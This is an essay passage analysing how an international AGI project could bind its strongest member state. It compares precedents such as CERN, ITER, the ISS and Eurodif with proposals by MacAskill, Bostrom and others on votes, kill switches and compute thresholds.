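CERN's members contribute mostly money. Each member's contribution adjusts with its national income, but every member keeps one vote. Pooling money also makes a member easier to replace. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969 (it rejoined in 1983), and the laboratory kept growing. In November 2024, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia, which was never a member, because of the war in Ukraine.

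ITER's members contribute mostly by making components at home and shipping them to France. Each country's companies learn to build parts of a fusion reactor, and governments find it easier to spend money on domestic industry than to send it abroad. But one late or faulty part can delay the whole project. Members once hoped to start the reactor in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034.

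Contributions in kind also make members harder to remove. Russia stayed in ITER after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a large magnet it had built reached the site in early 2023. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and replacing Russian parts would have caused more delay. If allies supplied essential components for an AGI project, the leading state would have a similar reason to keep those allies in, at least until it had all the components it needed. A strong member can still leave, as the US did in the late 1990s, when Congress would no longer pay for ITER's design phase. It returned in 2003.

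#### The International Space Station

Russia and the US need each other to run the International Space Station. Russian engines have provided most of the boosts that keep it in orbit, and American solar panels supply most of its electricity. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. In 2022 Russia announced that it would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028.

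This dependence was never equal or permanent. After the US retired its space shuttle in 2011, only Russia could take astronauts to the station. The price NASA paid for a seat rose from about $21 million in 2006 to about $90 million in 2020. The high price and the political risk made an alternative more valuable, and in 2020 SpaceX began flying American crews. American spacecraft can now raise the station's orbit too. A leading state with very capable AI might replace its partners' contributions much faster than the nine years the US took to replace Russian crew flights.

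#### Eurodif

In 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, which was building an enrichment plant in France. It also lent about $1 billion for the plant and gained a right to a tenth of the enriched uranium. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of Iran's nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. When it later asked for uranium, France refused to deliver.

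The two governments settled the dispute in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, roughly $1.6 billion in total, and Iran remained a shareholder but had no right to uranium. Iran had stopped paying first, so France had not simply cheated its partner. But Iran could not use its stake to obtain the uranium, because France controlled the plant, the technology and the uranium itself. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A country with a tenth of the shares in an AGI project could end up in Iran's position if it had no chips or model weights of its own.

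### The price of great-power membership

The US never joined the League of Nations, and the founders of the UN were determined to have all the great powers as members. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that each permanent member of the Security Council could veto any non-procedural decision, including action against itself. Smaller states, with Australia among the most vocal, objected at the San Francisco conference that spring, but the great powers made clear that there would be no UN without the veto. The US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

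The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their vetoes through major shifts in power, because any amendment to the UN Charter needs the approval of each of them. Over that period, Britain and France lost their empires, the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia took over its seat, and other countries overtook some of the permanent members economically. An AI agreement could protect its weaker members in the same way, if its founders gave them vetoes that could not be removed without their consent.

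But a veto can only block decisions inside the organisation. In 2003 the US and its allies invaded Iraq after failing to win the Security Council's approval, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution that condemned its invasion of Ukraine. The veto has kept the great powers in the UN but left the UN unable to restrain them, and restraining them is what an AI agreement would most need to do.

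### Which features would carry over?

Formulas agreed in advance have a good record. Intelsat's shares followed use and CERN's contributions follow income, so neither organisation had to renegotiate them whenever a member grew stronger or weaker. In an AGI project, though, a formula like Intelsat's might do harm, because tying votes to use or investment would give the leading state more votes as it grew stronger. A cap like Intelsat's 40 per cent would prevent this in principle, but the leading state would have to accept it while its power was rising, which the US did not have to do in 1971.

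Mutual dependence has also held projects together through serious political conflicts, but mostly where no member could quickly replace what the others supplied. Europe's new rocket and SpaceX's capsule each ended a dependence that had once seemed secure. Physical possession has been more reliable than legal ownership, as Iran's experience showed. This favours giving weaker members working chips and usable copies of the models rather than shares.

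None of the successful projects created a product that made one member far stronger than the rest, so they don't show whether an agreement would hold if that happened. Most also excluded military matters. Intelsat's permanent agreement exempted national-security satellites, CERN's convention rules out military work, and the partners in the space station agreed to use it for peaceful purposes. The strongest members therefore never had to choose between a project's rules and their own security. The Baruch Plan would have forced both superpowers to make that choice, and they never agreed on the plan. An AGI project could not easily exempt military uses, because the same model that designs medicines might also design weapons.

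## How would an international AGI project bind its strongest member?

In an international AGI project, several governments would fund AGI, oversee its development and control the result together from the start. Because no member would ever have AGI alone, none would have to give it up later. If one state instead built AGI alone and promised to share it, the others would have to trust that state just when it had stopped needing them.

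An international AGI project can bind its strongest member only if nobody else builds AGI first and that member cannot take the project over. The members could guard against rivals by banning large training runs outside the project and monitoring chips. A takeover is harder to prevent, because the strongest member will probably supply most of the money, the leading AI companies and many of the data centres.

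### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026. The US would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few important decisions. Forethought argues that this arrangement would secure most of the benefits of an international project and be more feasible and less bureaucratic. MacAskill uses a strict definition of AGI, which also requires it to do its work more cheaply than people can.

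Five of the nine founding members (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip plants, to make it easier for China to join later.

| Who holds the equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
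| The US | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, to stay well ahead of everyone else. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If everyone except the recipients of the reserved tenth paid in proportion to their equity, the US would owe about $578 billion of that and the other founders $167 billion.

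Under MacAskill's proposal, members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues suggest a strict ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²². MacAskill's looser limit is easier to police, but it leaves far more room for progress outside the project.

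#### Good standing

A country that does not join can still be "in good standing" if it verifiably stays below the threshold and does not attack members, for example by hacking them. It would then receive a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in products developed with AI, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

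The share of profits might not win over a country that hopes to lead in AI. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 per cent of the project's total equity from the reserved tenth. Even if the project's yearly profits grew as large as today's world economy, roughly $115 trillion, China would receive about $1 trillion a year. That is around a twentieth of its present GDP, or some $720 per person.

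Exclusion from trade could hurt more. As AI becomes part of most products, a ban on AI-related trade would cover more of the economy. But this penalty is for outsiders, and MacAskill's draft treaty specifies no comparable one for a founder that breaks the rules.

### How much can the US decide alone?

Members get votes according to their equity, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company develops the AGI, what limits its model spec must contain, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who is in good standing, and how to amend or enforce the treaty.

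Under these rules, the US would have at least 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block any major decision, including enforcement. If the US broke the treaty, the other members could not vote to punish it. MacAskill does not work through this arithmetic.

The two-thirds rule seems to constrain the US in return. If all the equity carried votes, the US would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision, and the other eight founders hold 15 between them. The US would therefore need support from all eight, or from some of them and a few later investors.

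But not all the equity carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, only the other 77 per cent would carry votes, and the US would hold 52/77 of them, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over two-thirds, so the US could pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. Its share of the votes could be higher if the reserved tenth carries none. MacAskill may intend that tenth to be non-voting, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

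| Who votes besides the nine founders | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 77.6% |
| Countries in good standing, through the reserved tenth | 67.5% |
| Countries that have bought the whole 23% | 57.8% |
| Both groups | 52.0% |

The US would probably also start with a supermajority, because the 23 per cent is sold in stages and unsold equity presumably has no votes. The US would keep that supermajority until other countries had bought more than 1 of the 23 percentage points if the reserved tenth has voting rights, or more than 11 if it doesn't. By then the project might already have chosen its developer and set the limits on the model spec.

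The drafters could prevent the US from ever passing a major decision alone by requiring votes equal to two-thirds of all equity, including equity that is unsold or has no votes. However, if only the founders had votes, they would all have to agree, because together they hold just 67 per cent of the equity.

The main text of the proposal contains a stronger safeguard, which requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision as well. Any four of the nine could therefore block it, however little equity they held. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule, which leaves the founders other than the US without a dependable veto. Even if the treaty included the rule, they would still need to make sure that the US could not remove it by amendment.

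A veto can help members stop something, such as the release of a dangerous model, but it doesn't help them enforce the treaty, because blocking a penalty leaves the violation in place. The draft also doesn't define deployment, so the US might argue that using a new model inside the project to speed up AI research is an ordinary decision, even though this could start an intelligence explosion. The project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, would have to cover internal use as well.

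### Could the US simply take the project over?

Votes restrain the US only as long as it respects them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) cites the Manhattan Project as a discouraging precedent. Britain and, to a lesser extent, Canada worked on the project with the US. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to share nuclear technology and to continue full cooperation after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946, after the bomb had worked, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut the allies off from the technology. Britain then had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

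Britain had a written promise but no control over the American plants. MacAskill tries to avoid this with the kill switches, the split key and the rule that half the project's compute must be outside the US. The other founders' power then depends both on their votes and on what they can physically switch off or refuse to unlock.

*An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, says in a footnote about the kill switches that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". It offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the project's chips and can destroy its own share if it thinks others are breaking the terms.

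This version would be much weaker, because the other founders could not destroy the American chips. If the founders divided the chips according to their equity, the other eight would own 15/67, or about 22 per cent. If they destroyed those chips and algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, the US would make up the loss in less than three months.

The order of construction also matters. MacAskill notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the US and that it would be easier to expand the supply there than in most other founding countries, so American data centres could be ready first. To prevent this, the treaty could require that no site open in the US until an equally large one is ready abroad. The draft has no such rule and specifies only the final split.

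#### Renegotiation after AGI

MacAskill wants the first agreement to be temporary, as Intelsat's was. The members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that people will be better at designing the institution after more thought and with AGI to help them.

But the new talks could take place when the US is at its strongest. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the American lead was shrinking, but after AGI that lead might be growing, and the other founders might have little left to offer. The draft does not specify what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continued, the US would keep its 52 per cent and could wait. The other founders would be safer if the US stood to lose something from a failure, for example if its majority on ordinary decisions expired at the deadline.

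### Why might the US agree to join?

MacAskill argues that the US would gain a lot from an international project. It would largely control the only project allowed to build AGI and would share the cost with other countries. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if AGI did not leave the US wholly dominant, and some of the best American researchers might prefer an international project to a national one. The US could also get priority access to chips, get its partners to refuse sales to countries not in good standing, and persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production.

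The other founders could also put pressure on the US. Besides withholding chips and equipment, they could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI. They could start a rival project, as Europeans did in aviation with Airbus, or buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project. At the extreme, some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. MacAskill expects governments to behave very differently from today if they think AGI is near. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because he asks so little of the US.

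A threat just strong enough to win minor concessions is unlikely to win the kill switches and foreign data centres that would actually restrain the US.

MacAskill thinks that if American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, sharing the cost will be a large part of an international project's appeal. He thinks such a project is more likely if they take an intelligence explosion seriously, because other countries would apply more pressure and the US would give up more for a larger gain. However, he expects American leaders to hold the more modest view. They might then accept a kill switch as a formality, whereas leaders who foresaw an intelligence explosion would know exactly what they were giving away.

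Events in 2026 suggest that the allies' leverage is weak. In June the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, because of domestic worries about cybersecurity. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) observes that the shutdown also cut off American allies, and that the US government hadn't seriously considered the effect on them. He still thinks mutual dependence is the best hope for most countries. But he argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and the US stays this unpredictable, a country that wants to be independent will need its own frontier system.

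No government seems to be proposing anything like MacAskill's project. On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for common safety standards and asked UN members to consider a new institution that could enable verification. The leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany signed, but those of the US, China, Britain and France did not (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The statement is not binding and does not mention building AI together.

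The US prefers looser cooperation. In October, it and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, an initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, give researchers more access to advanced computing and try new ways of funding science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). Governments can do all of this without sharing control of a frontier model.

### Would a joint project make things worse?

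A single project concentrates power, so whoever takes it over controls all of that power. If several companies compete under regulation, a takeover of one leaves the others independent. MacAskill accepts this risk because he thinks the realistic alternatives include a project run by the US government alone, where no other country could object. He also expects governments in a coalition to insist on checks, since each will fear the others, and he thinks few democratic leaders want to become dictators. This is a reason to prefer a joint project to an American one, but a less convincing reason to prefer it to private competition.

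MacAskill himself has become less sure of the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI that does what people want. Both changes weaken the case for an unusual institution.

Another worry is that a bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors. Letting the US decide most matters alone would help the project keep up, but it is also the plan's main weakness as a restraint on the US. Larger training runs would also help. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run ten times as large is worth about two years of algorithmic progress. However, the technology might arrive before the treaty is in place. Bostrom thinks a treaty would take longer to set up than a company under existing law.

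Involving more countries also makes leaks more likely. Bostrom warns that espionage would be hard to prevent with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. But private companies may not be able to keep their models secret either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping well-resourced states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. The Five Eyes have long experience of sharing secrets, but four of the nine founders are not members. Fear of leaks also matters for the balance of power inside the project, since the US could use it as an excuse to keep its partners away from the weights.

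The founders have only about 9 per cent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement unjust but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control over AGI. China could join as an ordinary investor, though the other members might vote to exclude it. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent on sale, it could not block a major decision without allies, and its main rival would have more than twice as many votes. China might well prefer to keep its own AI companies, which could lead to the race that the project was supposed to prevent.

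#### A world government by accident

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in *AGI and World Government* that a successful project could become too powerful for anyone outside it to control. Whoever governs the project decides what the AGI is trained to do, assuming developers can make AGI follow instructions. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one.

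Forethought considers this least likely if a private company builds AGI, because its government could step in. When a single state leads, other countries may be able to threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they get access. A coalition is harder to pressure because it has more military power and may contain the whole chip supply chain. Intelsat for AGI's membership makes it strong enough to ban rivals, but also leaves outsiders with fewer ways to resist it.

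MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies, because several governments with real control could oppose a member that turned authoritarian. They doubt that including every country would be safer. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the military or by a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

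They also want each country's voting power to be fixed. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or by raising children with robots. Fixed votes would prevent this but could become very unfair as populations changed.

Non-members would get large benefits and promises that the project would respect their sovereignty. These promises have the same commitment problem as any other, because the founders hold the kill switches and the split key. Giving non-members a few keys would make the promises more credible, though the US would probably resist this even more.

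A joint project might also follow a pause in AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers making the creation of such a project one condition for lifting limits on AI. It warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. If the pause could end only once a particular state had joined the project, that state would have considerable influence over how long the pause lasted.

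### A single laboratory, or a "CERN for AI"

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) would go further than MacAskill in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only their consortium would be allowed to train AI above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs, and members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not comply. The consortium's laboratory would be in a neutral place such as Singapore. It would first build safer models that matched the capabilities of existing ones, and make them more capable only once it had shown that they were safe.

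A laboratory on a neutral site would restrain the US better than a project with half its data centres in America. If the US left, the laboratory's machines and weights would stay behind. But the US would still have the chips it used for ordinary AI, and could train its own model if it decided to ignore the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility and the rules for enforcing the ban to others. They also admit that one centralised laboratory might slow down safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

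Miotti has since focused on a ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

Many people who want governments to develop AI together call for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, used the comparison when she announced a €200 billion AI investment plan. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* reported that €20 billion of this would pay for large computing centres open to all companies. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* noted that the Commission intended the plan mainly for EU countries, so it might exclude Switzerland,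 where CERN is based.

The newest European project is smaller. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that a public consortium will own. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* put its initial resources at more than €1 billion, partly in computing time and engineering support. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. If those chips performed like H100s at 40 per cent efficiency, they would take about seven years to reach MacAskill's threshold.

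A laboratory like this might help European science, but it would not bind the US. No rule would stop American companies from continuing their own work, and they would have far more compute than the laboratory. CERN can bring physicists together without banning other accelerators. A CERN for AI would restrain the leading state only if that state gave up its own frontier projects.

### A company that the whole world can own

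Bostrom would let private companies build AGI and let people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. He calls this open global investment and regards the present AI industry as an imperfect version of it. There could be one leading company or several. In his example of a single American company, one country might own up to 20 per cent, and shares with more votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI.

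The US would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks property law would make this promise more credible than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue. Wealthy and politically powerful Americans would also own shares, giving them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

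One of Bostrom's own examples shows the limits of legal protection. In 1868 the US guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. After prospectors found gold there, the army took the land in 1876–77. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this had been illegal and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land. Foreign shareholders might likewise get money when they needed control over the AGI. The US could pay them in full, as the Fifth Amendment requires, and still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

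The US government might not even have to seize the company. In Bostrom's plan, the government keeps the power to regulate the company and could stop it from selling its best models abroad. Foreign investors would still get dividends, but their countries could fall behind militarily. Bostrom expects rivals such as China to keep their own projects for this reason.

He therefore adds physical safeguards. Some data centres and model weights could be kept abroad, and the data centres in the US might run only while enough countries kept sending messages signed with their keys. Shutting these down would take two-thirds of the key-holders, so no country could do it alone. This guarantee would be much the same as in MacAskill's project, but with a company in place of an international organisation. The company would be quicker to create, though a treaty might still be needed to give foreign governments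 their keys.

### Banning only what shifts power

A project that takes over all frontier AI stops others from building useful systems. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests a narrower monopoly. It would cover only training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create something like an engineered pathogen. He singles out automated AI research because it could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

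Companies could build other large models with permission and oversight or, in a looser version, without asking first. Governments would use subsidies and prizes to encourage AI that helps people forecast, settle ethical questions or negotiate treaties. MacAskill thinks this would please the industry and give other countries less reason to race.

Only a few companies could afford such large training runs, so the project could audit them regularly and place supervisors inside them. Companies that cheated could lose the right to train models, and their managers could go to prison. MacAskill compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without an exact definition of every case. A reader of the proposal replied that it would be hard to define clearly which AI systems can do AI research. Someone might also fine-tune a permitted model until it could do forbidden work.

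If the limits held, they would prevent much of the power shift, so the weaker states would have less need for guarantees against the leader. But the limits bind companies more easily than governments. American courts could jail a manager who broke the rules, but they might not act if the US government had secretly ordered the violation. The other states would need their own inspectors and a way to stop the project.

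OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits that also don't require a joint project. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested on 30 November that developers agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the limit as safeguards improve. It wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Common limits would let a cautious company slow down without falling behind competitors, but an agreement among companies would not stop a government from building its own system.

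AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a "Plan A" meant to keep anyone from getting far ahead. Humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Countries would deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction" instead of trusting one jointly owned developer. Public research would make it harder for the leading state to keep a secret advantage, but it would also help anyone who wanted to cheat. The threat to destroy compute would have to remain credible throughout the delay, even if one country made its data centres much harder to attack.
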